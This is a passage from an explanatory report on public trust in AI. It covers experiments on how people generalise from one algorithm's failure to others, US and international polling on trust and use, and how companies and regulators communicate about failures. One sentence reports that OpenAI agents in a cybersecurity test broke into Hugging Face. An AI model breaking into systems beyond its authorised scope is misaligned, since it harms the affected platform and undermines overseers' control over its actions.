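| Unemployment benefits: the failure only | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| Unemployment benefits: the failure, and a note that the systems differ | 4.64 | 4.45 |
| Disability benefits: the failure only | 5.39 | 4.60 |
| Disability benefits: the second algorithm only assists a person | 4.30 | not tested |

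The note is good evidence that people were reasoning from one algorithm to another, but weaker evidence of how much they normally do so, because telling people that two systems have almost nothing in common practically tells them not to draw the inference. The result for human oversight is also less surprising than it looks, because the Michigan algorithm had worked alone and the second one would not, which gave people an obvious reason to expect fewer mistakes.

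### Why people generalise

Longoni and colleagues explain the effect with a finding from social psychology that people see groups they don't belong to as more uniform than their own. They asked 502 participants how similar the algorithms, or the people, doing this work in different states were likely to be. Algorithms scored 5.60 out of 7 for similarity, and people scored 4.46. In a statistical model, this difference accounted for about 70% of the gap in expected failures. Participants who scored higher on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms generalised just as much as those who scored lower.

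People rated similarity after making their predictions, so some may have chosen ratings to fit those predictions. The explanation may also be more elaborate than necessary. People know that companies sell the same software to many customers, so they could expect two algorithms to share a fault without thinking of algorithms as a social group.

With chatbots, they would often be right. The German university described earlier ran its own chatbot on the model behind ChatGPT, so its students would have had good reason to be careful with both if they heard of a fault in ChatGPT. They would have learned less from the news about a model trained by another company. If the woman with high blood pressure reads that a chatbot gave somebody dangerous advice about painkillers, she should be more careful with products that use the same model, and perhaps with drug questions on any chatbot, since the models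 learn from similar text. She has little reason to stop using a chatbot to translate a letter.

People who were uneasy about technology generalised more. In a study of 400 people, the gap between algorithm and person was significant only among those who scored above 3.17 on a five-point scale of discomfort with new technology. The average score was 3.41, so that group included a large share of participants.

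Four more recent experiments in different settings support the basic finding but suggest a different reason for it. In *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found each time that people generalised more from an AI's error than from a comparable human error. They attribute this to people's belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes.

The belief that AI systems never improve explains well why people would expect the same system to fail again. It explains why they would expect a different system to fail only if they also assume that the two are alike. The two explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. Telling people how systems differ should help if they think all systems are alike, while showing them that somebody has corrected the fault should help more if they think systems never improve.

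### Would people avoid a service because of the news?

Three of the studies by Longoni and colleagues asked whether people would apply for help from their own state if it used an algorithm, or a person, for the same kind of work. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers mean less willing, the averages were:

| Service | After an algorithm's failure | After a person's failure |
|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 3.15 | 2.63 |
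| Cash support for families | 3.97 | 2.93 |
| Consumer protection | 4.36 | 3.56 |

The differences matter because people who don't apply for benefits they need miss out on money. But most participants were imagining a need they might not have. Someone who can't pay the rent may apply regardless of what the state uses.

Much of the reluctance may also have little to do with the news. In the researchers' models, the expectation that the second system would make mistakes explained only a quarter to a third of each difference. The rest could come from a dislike of letting algorithms decide such things, which people may have had before reading the news.

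The same caution applies to the largest effect in the paper. After reading about a failure in monitoring child abuse, 200 people rated how much they would trust a police department in another state that used either an algorithm or a person for this work. The average rating was 2.52 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.02 for the person. Many people would probably distrust a police department that left child protection to software even if no such system had ever failed.

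All these studies also predate ChatGPT's release, and the systems in them made decisions about people who hadn't chosen to use those systems. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for two years can compare a news story with her own experience, but neither set of experiments shows how much weight she would give each.

### Less blame does not mean more trust

Some research suggests that people forgive machines more easily than they forgive other people. Longoni and colleagues describe experiments in which a company's reputation suffered less when an algorithm had caused the harm than when a person had. In other experiments, people felt less moral outrage at discrimination by an algorithm than by a person, or thought it more permissible for a self-driving car to harm a pedestrian than for a human driver to do so. One explanation is that people think machines have less control over outcomes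 than humans do, and so blame them less for bad ones.

Jones-Jang and Park's *How do people react to AI failure?* (2023) tested this explanation with 541 US adults. Some read about a patient who died two weeks after brain surgery performed by either an experienced surgeon or an "AI Robot Doctor". Others imagined that either a human jury or an AI jury had ruled against them in a lawsuit over their stolen life savings. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how fair the treatment or verdict was and how fair the situation was.

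People judged the AI more harshly than the humans, rating it 2.28 compared with 2.72. They thought the AI had less control, which made their ratings more lenient, but only by 0.03 points. They also thought it had performed less consistently, which made their ratings harsher by 0.10 points. Most of the gap remains unexplained. Some of it could come from the story, which described the surgeon as a veteran with a Harvard degree and gave the robot no qualifications.

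In a second experiment, 599 people imagined losing a lawsuit or failing to get their dream job. Some read that experts had given them a 97% chance of success, and others a 50% chance. Those given a 97% chance judged AI decision-makers more harshly than human ones, while those given a 50% chance judged the two about equally.

Jones-Jang and Park conclude that people expect machines to be perfect and react badly when they aren't. But the 97% figure referred to the applicant's chances, not the AI's accuracy. If a human interviewer rejects an outstanding candidate, people may assume that something went wrong in the conversation, whereas they may assume that an AI's rejection was an error. That difference would produce the same result even if nobody expected perfection.

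These findings are consistent with the evidence on generalisation, because judging who was to blame for a failure is different from predicting what will happen next, which is what trust depends on. The woman with high blood pressure might not blame a chatbot for bad advice it gave a stranger, since it can't mean harm, and still decide not to ask one about her tablets.

### News about AI in general

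Most news about AI isn't about failures. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) studied how people react to good news. They had 1,491 people from a panel that represents US adults read three short texts in March and April 2024, about advances in language, medicine and dating. All three advances involved AI for half of the participants, and none did for the other half. After each text, participants rated how much they agreed with the statement that they trusted the advance, based on the information provided.

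| Subject | The AI advance | The other advance | Difference in trust (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | How babies learn language through rhythm | −0.75 |
| Medicine | Detecting cervical cancer from images | An mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer | −0.23 |
| Dating | Chatbot companions such as Replika | The brain chemistry of romantic love | −1.22 |

People trusted the AI advance less in all three subjects, but the two largest gaps are hard to interpret. Trusting a chatbot companion, a product someone might regret using, means something different from trusting a fact about the brain chemistry of love. Only the medical texts compared two technologies with a similar purpose. The gap there was the smallest, and it was almost entirely among women, at about 0.35 standard deviations compared with 0.03 among men.

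The experiment can't show that reading about AI lowers trust, although the paper's title suggests that learning has an effect, because nobody rated their trust before reading and every group read a text. The AI texts may have raised trust in AI, but by less than the other texts raised trust in other science. Nikolova and Angrisani do show that favourable coverage of AI leaves readers less trusting than favourable coverage of other science does, so a developer can't assume that announcing a breakthrough will cancel out reports of a failure.

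A study in the Netherlands looked at what people actually read. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, collected 2,056 Dutch news articles about ChatGPT from January to October 2023. They also surveyed the same group of people repeatedly over those months, with 1,212 respondents in the first wave they analysed and 750 in the last. For each person and each wave, they estimated exposure to coverage of a given tone:

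exposure = sum over news outlets of (days a week the person reads it) × (its recent articles on ChatGPT) × (their average tone)

Coverage did teach people that ChatGPT existed. Among those who hadn't yet heard of it, an estimated 54% of people with high exposure (one standard deviation above average) would learn about it by the next survey wave, compared with 45% of people with low exposure (one standard deviation below). But the tone of the coverage didn't predict whether people came to think that ChatGPT would make society better or worse. The estimated effect of negative coverage was −0.01 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.08. Over the period, views became slightly more favourable.

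This result makes a large effect from ordinary coverage unlikely, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of a dramatic failure. The tone of the articles hardly changed during those ten months, so people had little to react to. The researchers also knew which outlets people usually read, but not which articles, and that imprecision tends to hide real effects. They also asked about ChatGPT's influence on society, and someone who thinks a chatbot is bad for schools can still believe what it tells her about a recipe.

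### Did the events of 2026 lower trust?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic warned that AI could cause human extinction, and there were further warnings from within the industry. Many polls followed:

- On 20 August, Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reported that people trusted the makers of AI even less than AI itself.
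- On 16 September, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two thirds of respondents warned of a moderate risk.
- On 30 September, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the share of Americans concerned about a possible threat to human survival at 73%.
- On 8 October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) gave the share who held that view as 64%.

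These figures don't establish the effect of the news, because a figure from late September can't show what people thought in June. The four polls also asked about different things, so their results don't form a trend. Reuters reported on 22 September, in *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), that anxiety had reached a new peak. That doesn't prove that an event made a difference, because a worry that grows steadily for years reaches a new peak almost every time somebody measures it.

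News also affects when pollsters ask about AI. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the same week as a series of warnings about the technology. When pollsters respond to events this way, they collect a lot of data just after a shock and little just before it.

Comparisons over several years have a different problem, which is that too much else happens in between. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in the 2026 poll, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. News of failures can explain this pattern only if liberals saw more of it or reacted to it differently. Politics probably played a part, since people take cues about new issues from the politicians and commentators they follow.

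These polls also don't measure whether people expect AI's answers to be correct. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and were optimistic about the scientific advances it might bring. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reported that three in five Britons said they weren't fans of the AI giants. The break-in gave no direct evidence about the accuracy of chatbots' answers, so people could reasonably trust AI companies less after it and still rely on the answers as much as before.

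### What would show that the news caused a fall

At a minimum, researchers would need to ask the same kind of people the same question shortly before and shortly after the event. They would also need large samples. If 1,000 people answer before and another 1,000 after, a change of up to about four percentage points could be due to chance.

If news of an AI failure breaks while a survey is under way, researchers can compare trust among people who answered before the news and people who answered after it. The two groups should be similar apart from what they had heard, but researchers would still have to check this, because the people who are easiest to reach tend to answer first.

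Even then, some other event in the same week could have caused the change, so it helps to compare people who heard the news with people who didn't. Suppose trust fell from 50% to 44% among people who had heard of the break-in, and from 48% to 46% among people who hadn't. The news would then account for about four points of the six-point fall, if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. They might not have, since people who follow the news closely would also have heard about other things that went wrong.

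It would probably be easier to compare OpenAI's later trust scores with its competitors', since the Morning Consult figures described earlier run to April 2026 and provide a baseline from before the break-in. However, the experiments on generalisation suggest that this method could underestimate the damage, because OpenAI's failure may also lower trust in its competitors. If OpenAI's net trust fell by six points and Anthropic's by two, the estimated effect would be four points. But if Anthropic's score fell only because people generalised from OpenAI's failure, the true effect on OpenAI would be six points, and the comparison would also miss the damage to Anthropic. A technology unrelated to AI would make a better comparison.

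Readers can't judge from a news story about one crash whether they should trust self-driving cars less, because they don't learn how many journeys ended safely. In *Anticipated emotions associated with trust in autonomous vehicles* (2022), participants in the low-trust condition instead read negative facts, including accident rates of 9.1 per million miles for self-driving vehicles and 4.1 for human drivers. Rates give people a much better basis for adjusting their trust than a story does, but they can also mislead, for example if one group reports minor bumps and the other doesn't.

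Finally, researchers would have to ask again some months later. In the betting experiment described earlier, people stayed cautious for dozens of questions after an AI made confident errors, but they had lost money on those errors. People who have only read about a failure might forget it sooner.

### What companies can say afterwards

The experiments suggest two messages that might help an organisation when somebody else's AI has failed. Telling people that AI systems differ lowered their estimate of the chance of another failure by about 0.5 standard deviations, and telling them that a person makes the final decision lowered it by about 0.8. These are large effects for messages of a sentence or two. But the company whose system failed can't use the first message, and the second is only worth believing if the person checks the system's work.

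That company could say it has corrected the fault. Longoni and colleagues cite earlier research in which bad advice reduced people's reliance on an algorithm more than on a person, unless the algorithm could learn. Together with Dai and colleagues' explanation, this suggests that evidence of improvement should help. Neither tested a real company's announcement, which people have more reason to doubt.

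A company might also be tempted to blame the AI. The research on corporate scandals suggests that this would hurt its reputation less than blaming an employee, but it could make people warier of other companies that use algorithms. In another study by Longoni and colleagues, 299 participants rated the chance of a similar failure elsewhere at 5.14 out of 7 when the story was about an algorithm, and at 4.21 when it was about a brand.

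One company's faulty algorithm can cause trouble for other companies. Best Buy, an American electronics chain, used another company's algorithm to limit how much each customer could return, and the algorithm wrongly barred many customers from making returns. According to Longoni and colleagues, the lawsuit that followed also named other companies that had automated their refunds. The customers may have had separate grounds for suing those companies, so the case doesn't prove that anyone unfairly generalised from one algorithm to others.

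Jones-Jang and Park suggest lowering people's expectations in advance by telling them that AI can err. They cite studies in which people were less disappointed by a robot if the researchers had described its abilities modestly. The evidence on disclaimers gives little reason to think that a general notice would lower expectations.

The evidence that corrections counter false information is stronger than the evidence that they improve trust. The correction to the misleading economics article described earlier reduced the article's influence, but that doesn't show whether readers think better or worse of a company that publishes a correction. A correction could make the company seem honest, or it could draw attention to a mistake that most users hadn't noticed.

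None of these experiments tested an apology. An apology might help with trust in honesty and good intentions, but it isn't evidence that the system has become more accurate. If a chatbot has given wrong drug doses, users need to know which questions it got wrong, over what period, and whether it now gets them right. The woman with high blood pressure could use that information to decide whether to check an answer she has already acted on.

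Researchers could test messages about an AI failure by showing people the failure, followed by an apology, an explanation, details of a repair or nothing. People would then use a system that was either repaired or still faulty. A good message would make people rely more on the repaired system but not on the faulty one.

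## Has public trust in AI risen or fallen, and does behaviour follow?

Americans have become warier of AI's effects on society and of the businesses that use it, but they trust the information it gives them about as much as they did a year earlier. Trust has risen in many other countries. People who trust AI more also use it more, yet Americans' use of AI has grown quickly without a matching rise in trust.

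Polls on this subject often seem to contradict each other because their questions differ. In November 2025, NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked 1,090 US adults whether AI would make society better or worse over the next 20 years, and 37% chose better (*AI Adoption Report*, 2026). Three months later, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults about AI's impact on society over the same period, and only 16% expected a positive one (*American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). Opinion is unlikely to have shifted that much in three months. Pew let people answer that the impact would be equally positive and negative, and 31% did, while NORC had no such option. Each trend in trust or concern described here therefore comes from one pollster repeating one question.

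### Trust in AI's information

Quinnipiac University asked US adults in April 2025 and March 2026 how often they could "trust the information generated by AI". It also asked whether AI would do more good or harm in their day-to-day lives, and what they had used it for.

| | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can trust AI's information almost all or most of the time | 22% | 21% |
| Can trust it only some of the time | 51% | 49% |
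| Can hardly ever trust it | 24% | 27% |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% | 55% |
| Have used AI to research a topic | 37% | 51% |
| Have used AI to analyse data | 17% | 27% |

Trust in AI's information barely changed, and the three-point rise in the share answering "hardly ever" could easily be chance. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good rose by 11 points, partly because fewer people were undecided. The share who had used AI for research rose by 14 points.

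NORC asked a similar question, "In general, how much do you trust the information provided by AI?", but only in November 2025. 5% answered "a lot", 45% "some", 31% "not much" and 19% "not at all". The answers varied a lot with how often people used AI in their personal lives, which NORC had also measured in April.

| Personal use of AI | Trust its information "some" or "a lot" | Share of adults, April 2025 | Share of adults, November 2025 |
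|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 80% | 14% | 21% |
| Weekly | 73% | 12% | 15% |
| Occasional | 56% | 23% | 26% |
| Never | 20% | 51% | 38% |

Weighting each group's trust by its size in November gives the overall figure of 50%, while weighting it by its size in April gives 43%. So if new users came to trust AI as much as existing users did, the spread of AI between April and November should have raised overall trust by about seven points.

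NORC suggests that familiarity builds confidence. But Quinnipiac found no rise in trust over a longer period in which use also grew. This may be because people who already trust AI are more likely to start using it, and using it doesn't make them trust it more. In that case, the users in NORC's poll would be more trusting than the non-users, but overall trust would stay the same as use spread. Alternatively, use may build trust while something else, such as bad news, reduces it.

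### Trust in "AI" and in AI brands

Morning Consult asks a vaguer question, "In general, how much do you trust AI, if at all?" Laughlin reports that the share of Americans who answered "not at all" rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026 (1,048 respondents). The share who trusted AI "some" fell from 28% to 22%, while the share who trusted it "a lot" hardly changed (16% and 15%). The nine-point rise is probably too large to be chance, but it comes from only two polls. The question doesn't specify what people should trust AI to do, so some may have been thinking of wrong answers and others of layoffs or faked videos.

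In Morning Consult's separate tracking of brands, average net trust in ten AI brands rose from 6.2 in January 2025 to a peak of 12.1 that October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. Whether trust in these brands has risen or fallen therefore depends on the starting month. The average weights all ten brands equally, including little-known ones such as xAI, so it doesn't represent the chatbots people mostly use.

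### Trust in businesses

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that attitudes toward AI worsened after two years of gradual improvement. In this survey, which Gallup runs with Bentley University, the share of Americans who trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, though it was still higher than in 2023 or 2024. The share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%, almost back to the 40% of 2023.

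When Pew polled Americans on a similar subject in August 2024 and February 2026, 59% both times had little or no confidence in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". This is compatible with Gallup's result, because polls 18 months apart would miss an improvement in 2025 that had disappeared by early 2026.

KSYL's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* reports that 69% of respondents to a June 2026 CNN poll trusted companies developing AI tools "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for their users. This is higher than Pew's figure, but it doesn't mean that trust fell between February and June, because CNN asked about a narrower set of companies and about users' interests rather than responsible development.

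### Concern about AI in society

Pew runs the longest of these US series, which asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
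| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The latest figures are from 22 to 28 June 2026. Pew Research Center's chart *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* shows a rise over the whole period, but almost all of it came between 2022 and 2023, as chatbots became widely known. Concern has stayed about the same since then, while the share of Americans who had heard or read "a lot" about AI rose from 33% in August 2023 to 48% in February 2026, according to another Pew series.

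Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March of that year and 1,320 in June and July, with 1,241 taking part both times. The share who expected AI's impact on the US over the next ten years to be negative went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% over the same period, so the survey could detect real changes in opinion.

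The 64% figure from autumn 2026 mentioned earlier comes from an Associated Press and NORC survey of 2,140 adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September and described in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). In that survey, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% thought it was developing too slowly and a quarter thought the pace was about right. Pew had found 63% for "too quickly" in February, but it offered "not sure" as an answer, and 16% chose it. Without that option, Pew's figure might have been several points higher, so the similar results may not mean that opinion held steady over the summer.

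Pollsters disagree on whether most people expect AI to do good. The University of South Carolina's *AI Public Opinion Tracker at USC* reports that positive views of AI's effect on society had grown into a majority by December 2025, but Pew's figure two months later was 16%. The gap is too large for timing alone to explain, so wording or sampling must account for much of it.

### Party, age and income

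Trust in AI can change a lot within groups while the national average stays about the same. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, in which 46% had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, about the same as in late 2024. Over that period, confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The respondents were volunteers from online panels, matched to the population by the researchers, so the exact levels are less certain than in a poll that selects people at random.

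Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found a similar divergence. In 2024, Democrats and Republicans had about equally little confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly. By February 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence. The share of Democrats who lacked confidence in the US government to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%.

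The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the earlier and later surveys, which probably explains much of the change in views of regulation. Confidence in AI itself may also have followed party loyalty. The change can't reflect how accurate chatbots are, because supporters of both parties use the same ones.

Young adults use chatbots more than older people do but are more pessimistic about AI. In Pew's February survey, 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of those aged 50 and over. In the same survey, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. Gallup found that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a year. The share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

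In NORC's poll, richer people, more educated people and men were more likely to trust information from AI. Among people with household incomes of at least $100,000, 58% had some or a lot of trust in it, compared with 35% of those with less than $30,000. The figures were 61% for people with a degree and 41% for those who had not gone beyond high school. For men and women, they were 54% and 46%. Graduates and men also used AI more, so these gaps may partly reflect differences in use.

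### Other countries

The polling company Ipsos asks people in about 30 countries whether they agree with a list of statements about AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* compiles four years of results. For the latest of these, Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults between 21 March and 4 April 2025.

| Statement | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 52% | 54% | 55% | 59% |
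| AI products make me nervous | 39% | 52% | 50% | 52% |
| Companies that use AI will protect my personal data | no figure | 50% | 47% | 48% |
| AI will not discriminate against any group | no figure | 56% | 54% | 55% |

More people came to see AI as useful, but trust in AI's fairness and in companies' handling of personal data did not grow. As in the Pew series, nervousness rose sharply between 2022 and 2023 and then levelled off. Ipsos has changed which countries it surveys, so small changes in these averages may only reflect that. There is stronger evidence that belief in AI's benefits has grown, because the rise also appears within individual countries. Between 2022 and 2025 it was 12 points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Great Britain.

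Excitement and nervousness about AI can also rise together. In India, excitement about AI products grew by 2 points between 2024 and 2025, while nervousness grew by 14.

Morning Consult's figures show that over the year to April 2026, net trust in ChatGPT fell in the US (by 1.4 points), Canada (3.1) and Australia (6.5), but rose in Indonesia (11.0), India (9.9) and Brazil (8.2). It also rose by 4.6 points in the UK, where it was slightly higher than in Sweden and the Netherlands, so Laughlin overstates the pattern when he describes distrust as almost entirely a problem of the rich English-speaking countries. In Japan, the share of people using ChatGPT rose by 15.5 points over the year, and trust in it rose too, so use doesn't always outpace trust.

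Comparisons between countries also suggest that people use AI more where they trust it more. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries about AI at work. Overall, 58% of employees used AI at least semi-regularly and 53% trusted it for work. In India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, more than 80% used it regularly, and trust was similarly high. In most of North America and Europe, about half used it regularly and between 40% and 48% trusted it.

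Part of this relationship may come from how the researchers measured trust. They asked, among other things, whether people relied on AI's output when making decisions, which only AI users are likely to do. The survey was also online, and its Nigerian participants were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general. The AI Index notes that in population-wide data, AI use is instead higher in richer countries.

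### What people compare AI to

Surveys like these record only the opinions that pollsters thought to ask about. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) instead asked Americans an open-ended question: "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" They surveyed roughly 1,000 people a month in 12 of the 16 months from May 2023 to August 2024, and collected nearly 11,800 usable answers. The most common answers compared AI to a tool (such as a calculator), a brain or a search engine.

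They then used language models to score each answer. A model estimated whether a metaphor treated AI as human-like by checking whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like because "he is a teacher" sounds more natural than "it is a teacher". Another program scored the answers for warmth and competence by comparing their meaning with lists of words for qualities such as kindness or skill.

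Over the period, human-like metaphors became about a third more common. Comparisons to teachers, friends and assistants increased, while comparisons to computers and search engines declined. The average warmth score rose by 41% and the competence score fell by 8%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scores have no natural unit, but people seem to have warmed to AI without coming to see it as more capable.

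People whose metaphors for AI were warmer or suggested more competence trusted it more and were more willing to use it. Age, gender, ethnicity and frequency of AI use explained 12% of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%. Cheng and colleagues surveyed different people each month, so they can't tell whether seeing AI as a friend makes people trust it or the reverse. Their data end in August 2024, well before the declines that Gallup and Morning Consult found.

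### How much has use grown?

Most surveys show rapid growth in AI use. In August 2024, Pew found that 33% of US adults had used a chatbot, and in February 2026 it found that 49% used one. Between these surveys, Pew changed its question from whether people had "ever used" a chatbot to whether they "ever use" one. The new wording leaves out people who tried a chatbot once and gave up, so it probably hides some of the growth. In the Rutgers surveys, the share of respondents who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in July 2026.

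Annenberg's two surveys are the only ones here that show any sign of a decline in AI use. The share of people who used AI almost every day fell from 22% in February and March 2026 to 16% in June and July, and the share who had not used it in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. Most of the same people answered both times, so differences between the samples can't explain this. The summer holidays may explain some of it, since near-daily use fell most among 18- to 29-year-olds, from 25% to 14%. But it also fell from 17% to 11% among people aged 65 and over, few of whom are students. A third survey would show whether the decline was temporary.

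Some growth in use is also weak evidence of trust, because people don't always choose to use AI. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job required them to use it. Search engines now put AI summaries above their results, and 60% of adults in Pew's February survey said they read them. Someone who distrusts AI may still read a summary because it comes first.

Distrust keeps some people from using AI. Of the adults in Pew's survey who didn't use chatbots, 45% said that not trusting them to give accurate information was a major reason. More cited a lack of interest (60%) or worry about their personal information (54%). The University of South Carolina found that the share of non-users who gave lack of trust as a reason doubled in a year. The share could have risen without distrust spreading, because as curious people start using AI, those who distrust it make up more of the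 remaining non-users. But that alone would have doubled the share only if half of all non-users had started within the year, which is faster than the growth in most surveys. Some people have therefore probably become more distrustful.

### Are the polls asking about the wrong thing?

The simplest explanation for the gap between trust and use is that most polls are about companies or society, while people decide whether to use a chatbot based on how useful they expect its answer to be.

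In Quinnipiac's polls, expectations of harm rose sharply while trust in AI's information stayed level. Gallup found that from 2023 to 2026, the share of Americans who thought AI did worse than people fell by 6 points for financial advice and 5 points for medical advice. Most of those who changed their minds now thought AI did about as well as people, not better. So people's opinion of AI's abilities improved somewhat, even as their trust in businesses' use of it fell in the last year. In Morning Consult's May 2026 poll, people's net trust in themselves to use AI responsibly was +16, while their net trust in AI companies was −14.

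The age differences are consistent with this. Young adults are the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society, but in NORC's poll 55% of 18- to 29-year-olds had some or a lot of trust in the information AI provides, compared with 50% of people aged 60 and over. That gap could be due to chance in a poll of this size, but there is no sign that young people's pessimism extends to the answers they get.

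This explanation accounts for much of the fall in stated trust, but not for the gap between how many people use AI's answers and how many trust them. In March 2026, 51% of the adults Quinnipiac surveyed had used AI to research a topic, but only 21% thought they could trust its information most of the time or more. So at least 30% had used AI for research without thinking they could trust it that often.

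Those people may not have relied on what they read. They could have used AI to find ideas or search terms, or checked everything it told them. These surveys mostly record whether people used AI and seldom whether they acted on its answers.

### Do people use AI where little is at stake?

People might also use AI without much trust because a mistake would do them little harm. Trust seems to depend on the subject. RISE Health's *Most adults don’t trust AI chatbots for health information* describes a 2024 poll by KFF, a US health policy organisation. About half of the public trusted chatbots to give reliable information on technology and on practical tasks such as cooking and home maintenance, but only 29% trusted them on health.

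People are also reluctant to let AI make important decisions about them. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten would let it make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. In the September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, only 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue in the November 2026 elections, and 10% to help them decide how to vote.

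But low stakes can't explain all use of AI, because many people ask it about their health. KFF found in 2024 that 17% of adults used chatbots for health information and advice at least once a month. Its 2026 figure was 29%, although the later question may also have covered other AI tools. KFF (2026) also found that 32% of adults had turned to AI for health information, including 16% who had used it for their mental health in the past year.

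They could still explain much of it, because many health questions are minor. A person might ask how long a cold lasts but see a doctor about chest pain. None of these polls recorded how serious the questions were, and people can misjudge that.

### Is checking worth the trouble?

Even people who expect some wrong answers may sensibly leave most answers unchecked. Checking an answer is worthwhile if

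chance it is wrong × chance the check would reveal this × cost of the mistake > cost of checking

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which bus to take. The answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, a check would catch 90% of mistakes, and taking the wrong bus would waste 30 minutes. Checking would save an average of 0.1 × 0.9 × 30 = 2.7 minutes. If the check takes five minutes, she is better off skipping it, even though she knows that one answer in ten is wrong. A mistake about blood pressure tablets could do her far more harm, so a five-minute call to a pharmacist would be worthwhile even if the answer were very likely to be right.

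Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* reports KFF's finding that about 42% of people who used AI for physical health advice never followed up with a professional. Some of them may have been trying to avoid the cost of seeing one. KFF found that 19% of people who used AI for health information gave being unable to afford a healthcare provider as a major reason for doing so, and 18% gave not having a regular provider. Not following up isn't always a mistake, since many questions don't need a doctor and people can check answers in other ways.

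News readers also keep using chatbots despite knowing that chatbots make mistakes. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier. Of those who ever got news this way, 57% said they came across inaccurate information at least sometimes. They may care more about convenience than an occasional mistake about the news, because the stakes seem low and checking takes effort.

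Another explanation, from KFF, is that people don't check because they think they can already tell what is true. In its 2026 poll, 56% of those who used AI for health information at least monthly were confident that they could tell true from false information in its answers. But the calculation above assumes that people have a realistic idea of how often an answer is wrong. In the experiments described earlier, people were only slightly better than chance at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Someone who overestimates this ability will check too little even when checking is easy.

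None of these surveys included questions about how much effort checking took or whether that was why people hadn't done it, so the results can't show whether the reason was effort or overconfidence. But effort probably isn't the whole explanation, because almost a third of participants in the search-button experiment never opened a web page, although it took only a few clicks.

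## What should developers and regulators tell users?

The most useful thing to tell users is which answers to check. A general warning that AI can make mistakes is easier to give, but it seems to do little, and with a good assistant it could even make users' decisions worse. As of late 2026, the law mostly requires other disclosures. The EU requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI, and some US states require developers to report serious safety incidents to the authorities.

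A message about an AI can be meant to raise trust, lower it, or calibrate it, which means raising trust where the system is reliable and lowering it where it isn't. A company selling a product usually wants to raise trust, while a health authority might want to lower trust in chatbots that give bad advice. Either message can change how much people trust the AI without helping them tell a right answer from a wrong one.

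Official descriptions of the EU's AI Act mix the aims of building trust and calibrating it. On one page, the European Commission writes that the Act's transparency rules should "foster trust and integrity in the information ecosystem". According to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, people who know they are dealing with an AI can "calibrate their trust in the content accordingly". If a chatbot is unreliable, calibrating trust means trusting it less.

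### How a warning can make decisions worse

Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time, and a user answering alone is right 60% of the time. She asks it 100 questions. A general warning might make her ignore a random fifth of its answers and use her own judgement instead. A more specific warning might flag ten answers as doubtful, including five of the assistant's ten errors. The table gives the results if she ignores only the flagged answers, and repeats the first two cases for an assistant that is right half the time.

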